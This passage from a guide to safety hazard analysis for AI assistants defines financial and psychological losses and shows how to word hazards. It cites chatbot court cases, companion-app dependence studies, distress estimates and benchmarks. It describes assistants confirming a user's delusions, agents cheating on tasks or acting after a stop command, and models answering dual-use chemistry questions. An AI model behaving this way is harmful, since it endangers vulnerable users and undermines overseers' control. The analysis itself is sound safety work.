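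"Damage to the information ecosystem" is too vague to define a loss, but a team can still include the loss if it names a particular public and a particular kind of question. For example, if the loss is that voters have fewer independent accounts of the facts in an election, the provider can ask its product the same factual question in many forms and languages and check whether the same error appears in all of the answers.

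### Bad financial advice

To define a financial loss, the team has to decide whose money it is and what to compare it with, even though these losses seem easier to define because money has units. An early legal case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but the airline did not refund the difference.

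Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's statements, and that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers have no reason to check one part of a site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision.

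In this case, Moffatt's false belief was a cause of the loss, not the loss itself. Moffatt would have lost no money if the airline had honoured the chatbot's terms, and it could have done so in February 2023, when an employee admitted that the words were misleading. The provider of a general assistant cannot honour the terms when its product misstates another company's refund policy, because it does not control that policy. The tribunal's reasoning about a company's own website does not settle who would be liable in that case.

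The size of the financial loss depended on what Moffatt would otherwise have done. The tribunal found that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare, and awarded the difference. But it also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. If the alternative was to stay at home, the advice cost Moffatt the whole fare, although Moffatt still got a trip to Toronto in the week after the death. Both comparisons are defensible, so a definition that specifies only "financial harm" leaves later analysts to choose between them.

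The most workable way to measure a financial loss from advice is to compare what the user paid or received with what they would have paid or received after accurate and disinterested advice. The advice must be disinterested because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, earlier research found that AI can persuade people to make purchases. If an assistant recommends a more expensive insurance policy because the assistant's provider earns a commission, the buyer can lose money even if every statement the assistant makes is true and the buyer is satisfied.

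### Fraud helped by the assistant

When someone uses an assistant to write scam messages, the user gains and the loss falls on a stranger who may never have used the product. A team that lists only what users can lose will therefore miss this kind of fraud.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could help scammers, who would no longer need a human worker for each conversation. Their fourth experiment gives some idea of how well such conversations can get people to give money, although it involved a genuine charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

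One pound is a small stake, and people may guard their savings more carefully. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. This is only slightly reassuring about fraud, because a victim has to be persuaded only once.

The donations also show why the amount of money moved does not measure loss. A donor who gave to a fake charity has suffered a loss, while one who gave the same amount knowing where the money was going has not. Loss from fraud is measured against what the victim would have done if she had known the truth.

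### Money spent or committed by the assistant

An assistant with access to an account can cause a loss without anyone believing anything false. It may buy something the account holder never asked for, or misread an instruction and book a hotel for the 12th instead of the 21st.

An assistant can also commit money that it has not yet spent. If it accepts a one-month free trial that turns into a yearly subscription, no money leaves the account until the trial ends, and a loss defined as "money spent" would not include the charge until then. The definition should therefore cover money that the account holder owes.

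It is natural to measure a financial loss against what the account holder agreed to, but instructions are often loose. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight probably doesn't want two overnight connections. The team has to decide whether a bad deal that follows the instruction counts as a loss, and it could reasonably treat one as bad advice that the assistant acted on itself. The payee may also lose money, for example when a hotel holds a room for a booking that the guest later disputes.

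### A four-part test for the wording

A definition of a loss is usable if a reader can tell who loses, what they lose, against what baseline, and how anyone would find out. The definition itself should state who loses and what they lose. The baseline and the means of discovery can go in a note beside it, so that the entry stays short and names no component or cause.

| Kind of loss | Poor wording | Repaired wording | Compared with | How anyone would find out |
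|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information acted on | A user decides on faulty information | A person loses a home or a legal right | Their position after a correct answer, or an admission that the assistant didn't know | Complaints, and expert checks on sampled answers |
| Private information disclosed | Loss of sensitive information | Someone learns private facts about a person without that person's agreement | What the recipient could easily have learned otherwise | Tests with invented private details, and a complaints route open to non-users |
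| Manipulated beliefs | A user is persuaded | A user loses the chance to make up their own mind on a public question | The view they would have reached from accurate information and a source whose interests they knew | Fact-checking and controlled experiments |
| Damage to shared knowledge | Damage to the information ecosystem | Voters have fewer independent accounts of the facts in an election | The accounts available without the assistant | The same question asked many times, by the provider and by outside researchers |
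| Bad financial advice | Financial harm | A user pays more or receives less money | The result of accurate and disinterested advice | Complaints, and checks against published prices and terms |
| Fraud | The assistant is used for scams | A person hands over money to a fraudster | What they would have done if they had known the truth | Reports from victims, banks and police, matched with the provider's records |
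| Money spent or committed | Unauthorised transactions | An account holder pays or owes money without having agreed to it | The instruction they gave | Receipts and statements compared with the recorded instruction |

"The assistant is used for scams" is a poor wording because it describes a use of the product, which belongs in the later work on hazards and causes. The word "unauthorised" is also a poor choice because it is ambiguous. A bank may regard any payment made through the customer's own login as authorised.

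A team that wants a shorter list could merge the three financial entries into "a person loses money", since the definition of a loss should not depend on its cause. The team should still keep all three notes. Otherwise, the staff who monitor this loss may count only complaints from account holders and miss fraud victims who have no account.

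## Defining psychological losses

Financial losses can show up on a bank statement, but psychological losses have no comparable record. For example, a widower who talks to an assistant about his wife every night may be sleeping better after six months, but he may also have stopped returning his brother's calls. A team that lists only "psychological harm" as a loss hasn't said which changes in his life it wants to prevent.

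### Why these losses are hard to pin down

Psychological harm can build up over many conversations, none of which looks harmful alone. A widower may benefit from one kind reply, but two hundred of them may help him avoid everyone else. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They looked for 14 behaviours that can accompany unhealthy reliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, so a reviewer who checked messages one at a time would see mostly ordinary conversation.

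Evidence over longer periods is limited. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up heavy social use reported lower well-being, apparently mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The average effect was small. Using the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively was associated with spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less of that time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations by this route.

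A few people could still have suffered serious losses even with an average that small. But the study measured time with others only in the second survey, so it can't show whether the chatbot displaced friends or people who had lost friends turned to it.

Users also differ in how vulnerable they are. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for MIT and OpenAI that asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Its nine conditions combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic the participant chose). People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end, and people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent on ChatGPT. These findings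 are exploratory because the researchers did not randomly assign these characteristics, but they suggest that a definition based on the average user would miss the people most at risk.

Many users are lonely or unwell before they first open the app, which makes it hard to tell what the assistant contributed. In the same trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and they saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk for longer. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, has a similar problem. People who used the chatbot mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, but they also tended to have fewer friends and relatives, and that isolation could explain both their use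 of the chatbot and their lower well-being.

The same reply can comfort one person and hurt another. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts had been telling her chatbot about her problems, and it encouraged her to see a therapist. Another user might have been grateful for this standard advice, but the woman answered that she couldn't afford a therapist and was starting to hate herself.

A psychological loss has to be defined by what happens to the person. "The assistant gives a harmful reply" describes a hazard, and it would also be an unreliable definition, because even experts disagree about which replies are good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only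 71% to 77% of the time.

### Separating outcomes from the conditions that lead to them

The team can sort psychological harms the same way it sorted false beliefs, by asking whether the person would mind the harm in itself or mainly because of what it leads to.

| Candidate | Best fit | Why an analyst might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury by self-harm | Loss | Few would, although the cause is often in dispute |
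| A disorder that begins or gets worse | Loss | Clinicians may draw the line between distress and disorder in different places |
| Lasting damage to relationships or independence | Loss | Some people are better off without a particular relationship |
| A passing bad feeling | Neither | The feeling may be intense |
| A delusion that the assistant reinforces | Condition | The delusion may already be part of a disorder |
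| Care that comes late | Condition | Months of avoidable suffering are bad in themselves |
| Dependence on the assistant | Condition, up to a point | Some people experience the dependence itself as the harm |

Excluding passing feelings greatly reduces any count of harm. Nguyen and colleagues found harm connected to the chatbot in 12 of their 114 transcripts, or 10.5%. Of the 117 instances they recorded, 37 were "negative emotions" and 14 were anger. One came from a user who felt bad after realising, during a conversation with the chatbot, that she should not have made fun of her boyfriend's interests, a realisation that may have made her a better partner. A team that counted every unpleasant feeling as a loss would push the assistant toward flattery.

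An assistant that reinforces a user's delusion creates a condition that can lead to a loss. Suppose a woman tells the assistant that her family is plotting against her, and over several weeks it agrees. The loss occurs if she develops psychosis, or if psychosis she already had gets worse, even if she never acts on the belief.

Clinical models of how mental illnesses progress help to show when a condition has become a loss. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these models. One describes four stages leading up to psychosis, with the estimated risk of developing the illness rising from 6% in the first stage to 11%, 28% and then 49%. A team could reasonably count a lasting move from the second stage to the third as a worsening, without waiting for a diagnosis.

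The same researchers started from 18 reported cases of severe harm and wrote 2,160 scenarios in which a simulated user gets steadily worse. They ran the scenarios on four language models and had another model grade the replies. The grader judged that about 37% of the replies made further harm more likely. It saw each exchange without the earlier conversation, and the users were scripted, so the figure doesn't measure how often real people get worse, and the stages are more useful to an analyst than the percentage.

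Delayed care is a condition rather than a loss because people mind the illness or death that earlier treatment might have prevented, not the delay itself. An analyst could object that someone who recovers after six extra months of depression has still lost those months. The team can answer this by defining the loss as a disorder that begins, gets worse or lasts longer.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, shows how these distinctions apply when the cause of a loss is disputed. A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, she alleges that before his suicide he had formed a strong attachment to a Character.AI persona, pulled back from his life offline and come to relate to the chatbot as a romantic partner. His death is established, but the complaint does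 not prove that the attachment caused it or that he would have lived without the chatbot.

The team doesn't have to wait for a court to settle that question, because the purpose of a hazard analysis is to prevent future cases. The boy's death is the loss, and the alleged attachment and withdrawal are conditions that might lead to such a loss. The team has reason to examine those conditions as soon as it is plausible that they could lead to one.

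### When dependence counts as a loss

Analysts are likely to disagree most about dependence. Nguyen and colleagues set out to separate the ways people rely on a chatbot from the harm that follows, but their list of 14 behaviours includes "emotional dependence" and their list of 35 kinds of harm includes "dependency". This overlap suggests that the concept probably covers more than one thing.

The case for treating dependence as a condition rather than a loss is that people can depend on someone, such as a sister who calls every week, without losing anything. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that emotional reliance on an AI is not inherently a problem. On this view, harm comes later, if the user drops other people or if the provider changes or withdraws the product. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *Disrupted Companionship*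 (2026), a study of such events, traces their possible consequences to the relationships that users had formed.

The case for treating chatbot dependency as a loss comes from people who want to stop and can't. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. They assigned 176 posts to a theme of addiction, dependency and displaced relationships, and 153 to relapse, recovery and support. People who join a forum about addiction are not typical users, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. But these users are stakeholders, and they find losing control over their own time unacceptable.

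Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found experimental signs that attachment can grow as enjoyment fades (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user. In a randomised trial, 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

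Most of that growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some sadness at the end of a pleasant routine is normal, so the result doesn't show that they had become addicted. But it does mean that a provider cannot take continued use as proof that people are enjoying the product.

The most workable rule is to treat dependence as a condition until the person can no longer cut back despite wanting to, or can no longer manage decisions and feelings that they used to manage alone, and then to count it as a loss of some independence. The clinical model of addiction that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues use makes a similar distinction between its first stage, excessive use, and its second, loss of control with failed attempts to quit. Under this rule, a contented user who talks to an assistant every evening but could stop has not suffered this loss.

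It also leaves out somebody who has given up every friend for the assistant and is happy about it. Defining the loss as lasting damage to relationships would cover that case, but an analyst who puts more weight on personal choice might say that the user has chosen how to live. The team should record the disagreement. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so under that definition the user's happiness does not by itself rule out a loss.

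Teams should look for dependence in impersonal conversations as well as emotional ones. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, longer daily use was associated with a larger increase in emotional dependence among participants assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that some heavy users may come to rely on a chatbot for making decisions and solving problems, both of which general-purpose assistants help with.

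### From a published rate to a number of people

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

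(For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, written that week, gives the number of weekly users as more than 800 million. The calculation for suicidal planning is then:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

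The same method gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. Adding the three numbers would double-count the people who show more than one sign. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total would also be wrong, since many of the same people probably appear week after week.

Even the weekly numbers are uncertain. OpenAI calls them initial estimates that may change materially as its methods and users change, and says that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false positives. The count also misses people who are planning suicide but never mention it.

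The more important limit is that the 1.2 million figure measures exposure, meaning how many people in apparent danger were using the product, rather than how many the product harmed. The estimate is based on what users wrote, and most of them may have been in danger before they wrote it. It doesn't measure whether ChatGPT's reply helped or what the person did after closing the app. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in a thousand of these people and better for ten in a thousand, the count would still be 1.2 million.

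A change in the number would be just as hard to interpret. It could rise because conversations were driving more people to despair, or because more people in despair had found the assistant worth talking to. Researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use the assistant to tell these explanations apart.

Error rates from OpenAI's automated tests don't give a reliable estimate of how many people receive a poor reply, and a poor reply is not yet a loss. The updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people gives 108,000 people a week who receive a poor reply. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

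The exposure figure still helps the team decide which users the worst case has to include. With 560,000 people a week showing possible signs of psychosis, some users will certainly have it, even if a large share of those cases are false positives. Users with psychosis therefore belong in the worst case.

### What users would otherwise have done

Any definition of psychological harm that uses the word "worse" implies a comparison, most obviously with the person's life if the assistant did not exist. Some people would have talked to a friend or a therapist instead, but the woman who couldn't afford a therapist might have talked to nobody. The team seldom knows which alternative applies to a particular user, and it can change. The widower may have had nobody to talk to in the first month, but by the sixth his brother may have been calling every week.

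Research offers only limited help. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants were slightly less lonely on average after four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as holidays or the season. Kirk and colleagues came closer to a baseline with a second trial, in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once during the month. They concluded that four weeks of regular conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. That conclusion is based on averages in a sample chosen to represent British adults, so it is weaker evidence about somebody who is grieving and alone.

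Nguyen and colleagues had to set their own baseline when labelling transcripts. They counted a user's distress as harm only if it arose from the interaction, grew worse through it or resulted from relying on the AI, not if the user merely told the chatbot about distress that came from elsewhere. This is a fair rule for studying companion relationships, but it is too narrow for a provider. If a user describes a plan to kill himself and the assistant changes the subject, the assistant has not caused or deepened his distress, but a better reply might have saved him.

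For design, it is more useful to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the same assistant had responded well. The provider can control how the assistant responds but not whether the user has friends. The comparison with having no assistant at all is still useful when the company decides whether to offer a companionship feature or open it to teenagers. The team should note beside each loss which comparison it is using. A death counts as a loss without either comparison, although an investigation into its cause will need one.

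Some users say a companion chatbot eased their loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a definition that ignored these benefits would favour an assistant that ends every sad conversation at once. But if the team subtracts losses from benefits, many small comforts can offset severe harm to a few people. For example, a feature might make 10,000 people a little less lonely and make psychosis worse in 20. The net score might be positive, and the team would then have no reason to look for a version that keeps the comfort and protects the 20.

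The team can avoid this by treating the harm and the benefit separately. It records the worsened psychosis as a loss, however many other people the feature helped. To protect the benefit, it defines a second loss, people going without help they need, which would occur if the company removed the feature and left lonely people with nothing. Designers then have to satisfy constraints from both losses. If no design can, managers have to choose which loss to accept, and their choice will be on record.

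The same approach works within one person's life. If the widower sleeps better but has lost touch with his brother, the better sleep doesn't cancel the lost relationship. His brother has lost something too. Zhang and colleagues point out in their follow-up study that when people turn their attention to AI companions, their friends and relatives lose company and support.

### Three loss statements and their indicators

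The following wordings state who loses what, and the other columns supply the baseline and the means of discovery that a usable definition needs.

| Loss | Compared with | Observable indicators |
|---|---|---|
| A person dies or is injured by self-harm | No comparison needed | Reports from families, clinicians and coroners; court filings; conversations in which a user describes an attempt |
| A person develops a mental disorder, or has one that gets worse or lasts longer | Their likely course if the assistant had responded well | A lasting move to a more severe clinical stage; repeated surveys of users who consent; reports from clinicians |
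| A person lastingly loses close relationships, or the ability to manage without the assistant | Their earlier life, and that of similar people who use the assistant less | Less time with other people; failed attempts to cut back; rising scores for dependence; complaints from relatives |

Each indicator can mislead. For the first loss, the provider's own records are weak evidence, because users stop typing whether they have died or lost interest. The provider therefore needs a way for families and clinicians to contact it, even if they have no account. It can also track how often the assistant responds badly to explicit signs of danger. This rate measures a hazard rather than a loss, but the provider can check it every week instead of waiting for a death to learn that something is wrong.

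For the second loss, the team has to follow the same people over time. A single conversation may show that somebody is unwell, but not whether they are getting worse. Comparing users with their own earlier answers also partly accounts for prior illness, but many illnesses get worse or better by themselves, so the team should compare groups of users who received different versions of the product where this is ethical.

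For the third loss, a provider could adopt the questionnaires Fang and colleagues used, which cover loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Scanning conversations automatically is less promising. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise their 14 behaviours, and at least one set-up did well on 12 of them. The models never recognised the other two, which were saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning to the chatbot compulsively. Those two are among the closest to this loss, but the transcripts contained too few instances (five and one) to test detection of them properly. Usage logs would be a better place to look for compulsive return, and asking users about their lives offline would reveal more about lost friendships.

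Nguyen and colleagues also tested their detectors on samples in which one message in five showed the behaviour. Most of these behaviours are far rarer in real use, so the detectors would raise many more false alarms for each true case. A false alarm does harm if the product responds by interrupting a conversation that somebody finds helpful. Monitoring can also cause a loss, since it means analysing people's most intimate conversations, and a leaked list of users who seem suicidal would be among the worst disclosures a provider could make. Surveys of volunteers and group-level counts are safer ways to track these losses. The team should keep records about named individuals only where somebody will use them to help that person.

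## Writing hazards as states of the system

After defining the losses, the team writes the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas set three criteria. A hazard must be a state or condition of the whole system, not a fault in one component or a fact about the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be something the designers want to prevent altogether.

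They give a formula for the wording:

hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses

The hazard statement "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" has all three parts when it is followed by the relevant losses in brackets. An equivalent for an assistant is "The assistant gives health advice that does not fit the patient (death or injury)".

Leveson and Thomas recommend combining hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten, because a long list is hard to review and makes omissions harder to notice. A short list can work even for a product with thousands of uses, because a hazard describes a condition rather than a subject. For example, one hazard about unsuitable health advice can cover fever medicine, diets and exercise after surgery. The team can add detail later by dividing a hazard into sub-hazards.

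### Common mistakes and their repairs

Most first attempts at a hazard for an assistant break one of these rules.

| First attempt | Mistake | Repaired hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The model hallucinates | Names a cause | The assistant gives health advice that does not fit the patient (death or injury) |
| The assistant produces harmful output | Circular | The assistant gives a user working instructions for a weapon that can kill many people (death or injury) |
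| The safety filter fails | Names a component | The assistant withholds help that a person urgently needs (death or injury; going without needed help) |
| The user is suicidal | Describes the environment | The assistant carries on as normal after a user describes a plan to kill himself (death or injury) |
| The assistant departs from its specification | Assumes that the specification is safe | The assistant keeps confirming a user's unfounded belief that her family is plotting against her (a mental disorder begins or gets worse) |
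| The assistant makes an unintended payment | Ambiguous | The assistant spends or commits money without the account holder's agreement (loss of money) |

Hallucination, the usual word for a model's confident inventions, is only one way for a parent to receive the wrong dose. The assistant might also copy an adult dose accurately from a reliable page, or quote guidance that has since changed. A team that lists hallucination as the hazard will test for invented facts and could miss both of these errors. Leveson and Thomas leave identifying causes to the later steps for this reason.

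"Harmful output" is circular as a hazard because the hazards are supposed to define what counts as harmful. If they don't, each analyst in the third step has to decide again whether an action is unsafe, and two analysts may disagree. Constraints derived from such a hazard have the same problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives "the system should be safe" as an example of a constraint too vague to test.

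"The safety filter fails" doesn't specify whether the filter let through something it should have blocked or blocked something it should have allowed. The repaired version in the table covers wrongful blocking, and the hazard about weapons covers one case of wrongly letting something through. A filter can also make either error while working as designed, because somebody chose the threshold at which it blocks text.

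Leveson and Thomas warn against treating hazards as failures. In their example, an analyst who looks only for technical failures may leave out an aircraft that flies into the ground under control. Likewise, an assistant trained to be supportive could meet its specification while agreeing with a woman, week after week, that her family is plotting against her.

Rismani and colleagues come close to this mistake in one hazard they list for an AI sepsis warning tool: the system creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements. If someone set those requirements too low, the tool could meet all of them and still miss an infant with sepsis. Writing the hazard as "the tool gives no warning for an infant who is developing sepsis" would cover that case too.

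### Other meanings of "hazard"

Hazards borrowed from other work on AI safety may not meet these criteria, because people use the word in several ways. Rismani and colleagues, for example, use it more loosely to mean any potential source of harm. In their roofing example, the hazard is the possibility of workers falling from an unguarded edge. Under the stricter definition, the hazard would be a state such as "workers are near an unguarded edge", which a site manager can look for and end.

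In benchmarks, "hazard" often means a type of content. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of general-purpose chatbots in 12 "hazard categories", including violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and specialised advice. The official test sends the chatbot 1,000 confidential prompts for each category, written as if by malicious or vulnerable users. A group of language models then judges whether each reply breaks the rules, and the chatbot receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

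These categories are useful for measurement. If a chatbot often encourages self-harm in the test, its provider knows that a related hazard can occur. But Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. A good grade also doesn't show that a product avoids its hazards.

For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the judges check whether a reply includes a disclaimer, not whether it is accurate. A reply recommending an adult dose for a two-year-old would pass if it also suggested asking a pharmacist, while correct advice without a disclaimer would fail. The rule makes judgments more consistent across thousands of replies, but it doesn't test for the hazard of health advice that doesn't fit the patient.

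The test also has no category for wrongful refusals. A chatbot that refused every prompt would break no rules and earn the top grade, which requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of replies. The provider needs a separate test for wrongful refusals.

The categories also miss hazards that develop over a conversation. MLCommons, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, limits it to one prompt and one reply, and excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. Suppose a woman tells an assistant on Monday that her brother has stopped calling, and the assistant says that this must hurt. On Thursday she suspects that he has turned the family against her, and the assistant calls her suspicion understandable. The following week it helps her list the evidence and then write a message cutting off her whole family.

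None of those replies clearly breaks a rule in any of the 12 categories. The hazard is the state the conversation has reached, in which the assistant is the main support for a belief nobody has checked. A filter that examines one reply at a time can't detect this state, so nobody will look for a way to track it until the hazard list includes it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses "hazard" in another sense, for harmful capabilities and behaviours that the company measures in each model. For example, it reports how often safeguards against chemical misuse fail under attack. These results are evidence about what one component can do, so they are most useful in the fourth step, when the team looks for causes.

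### How bad is the worst case?

The second criterion is the hardest to apply to an assistant. It makes a state *s* a candidate hazard if the set *E* of environments under consideration contains at least one environment *e* in which *s* leads to a loss:

there is some *e* in *E* such that *s* and *e* together lead to a loss

If *E* contains every possible reader, almost any true answer meets this criterion for a hazard. A list of foods that contain peanuts helps protect people with a peanut allergy, but someone could also use it to poison one of them. Taken alone, the criterion would make the assistant's ordinary operation a hazard.

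Leveson and Thomas avoid this problem for machines with the third criterion. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a loss in the worst case, but it is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly to do its job. By the same rule, "the assistant answers questions about food" is not a hazard. The team has to find a narrower condition within normal operation, such as "too close to another aircraft" for an aircraft, or "the assistant helps a user who has said that he wants to poison his wife" for an assistant.

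Writing hazards as system states works less well for dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can put the assistant in the same state by asking the same question. The toxicologist needs the assistant to enter that state, but the poisoner's intended victim needs the provider to prevent it. A general assistant has no fixed purpose that would settle which need takes priority.

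The control test used to draw the boundary rules out hazard entries about what readers intend or believe, but it does little to narrow the list of answers, since a provider can block any answer, including every answer about chemistry. The test also doesn't show what blocking would achieve. If the same text is in a library book, the provider controls whether its assistant repeats it but has little effect on whether a poisoner can find it.

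A third approach is to describe the worst-case environment more precisely. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) borrows a method from the study of natural disasters that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of potential harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure is who or what the eruption could reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would affect them, which depends on factors such as shelters and evacuation plans.

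The division shows that products can be risky for different reasons. Zanotti and colleagues argue that a video recommender may do little harm to each person but reaches an enormous number of them. A social robot in a care home reaches only a few people, but they may be especially easy to mislead or upset. They call language models "multi-hazard systems" because the same model can contribute to a misdiagnosis, a bad investment or a piece of malware.

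Although Zanotti and colleagues use "hazard" in the looser sense, an STPA team can use exposure and vulnerability to define its worst case. The team might specify a 13-year-old who lied about her age, or a man with psychosis who talks to the assistant every night, rather than "a reader who will believe anything". A product with hundreds of millions of users almost certainly has both kinds of user, and the team can ask which states of the assistant would lead to a loss for them.

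The division also suggests ways to reduce risk without changing the answers, such as releasing a product to fewer people at first. Zanotti and colleagues recognise that this approach is limited, because some dangers may emerge only when a whole society uses the product. They also accept that nobody can directly reduce an unspecified hazard. They suggest restricting use in worrying areas, such as medical diagnosis, but restricting medical use would also deprive a parent of advice about a feverish child.

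The danger from dual-use information depends on the user's intentions and skill, but exposure and vulnerability describe the potential victim. A poisoner's wife, for example, may be exposed and vulnerable without ever using the assistant. Restricting access might reduce the number of poisoners among the users, but it doesn't help the assistant distinguish the remaining ones from toxicologists.

AILuminate's rules for judges allow a chatbot to give information that is generic, high-level and too indirect to act on, unless the user shows bad intent. The chatbot must not enable crime or self-harm by sharing obscure or non-public knowledge, or by combining available facts into a plan of action, even if the user seems harmless. This lets a team define the hazard by what the answer contains, without having to guess the user's intentions. However, specialists often need the knowledge that the rules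 treat as too uncommon to share.

Some evidence suggests that current models don't apply a consistent limit of this kind. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of roughly 30 leading models on 600 realistic chemistry questions with ambiguous uses. Scale AI developed the test with a US government centre for testing AI. Models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dual-use, which may often have been right because the questions also had legitimate uses. But the researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and did not find this pattern. The models' answers were accurate only about half the time, so some would have been of little use.

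The team should probably use all three limits and define dual-use hazards by what the answer adds to the reader's abilities. For example, the provider can prevent the state "The assistant gives someone a working procedure for a mass-casualty weapon that they could not otherwise have put together" without giving up much ordinary use. Questions about common poisons are harder, because no wording of the hazard can distinguish between two people who type the same question. The team has to choose how much detail the assistant may give, and record who could suffer a loss from that detail and who could suffer one from its absence.

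### Loss of control as a test case

"Loss of control" is a good test of the difference between hazards and losses, because it sounds like a loss but many people use it for a dangerous state. Barrett and colleagues report both views. On one view, which they attribute to Francesca Gomez, losing control of an AI system is itself a harm, alongside death or financial loss, and people should prevent it whatever else follows. They describe this harm as psychological. On the more common view, loss of control puts a system into a hazardous state that may lead to harm. If people's well-being depends on a system that nobody controls anymore, they are in danger but have not yet been harmed.

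The quoted definitions don't settle the matter. The EU's code of practice refers to *risks* from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report describes a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

The case for treating the end of human control as a loss is that people value being able to run their own affairs. If an AI system permanently took over a country's government and ruled it well, many citizens would still feel they had lost something. Treating this as a loss also makes the team look for earlier states that could lead to it, such as an agent being able to change its own permissions.

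Loss of control is easier to classify as a hazard, rather than a loss, when control can be regained. If an agent ignores a stop command for ten seconds and does nothing important in that time, few people would say they had lost anything they value. An engineer would still want to prevent the delay, because the agent might send a payment before it stops.

"Loss of control" is a poor way to word a hazard. STPA treats every accident as a failure of control, so the phrase could describe almost any hazard, including a wrong dose. In practice, it covers very different events. Gray Swan, for example, uses it as the category for a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

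The team can fix the wording by stating who can no longer control what. For a consumer assistant, a usable hazard is "The assistant keeps acting in a connected account after the account holder has told it to stop (loss of money; disclosure of private facts)". A lasting loss of people's ability to govern the systems they depend on is better treated as a loss than as a hazard. If one provider's analysis covers only part of the path to that loss, the rest belongs in a joint analysis with other organisations.

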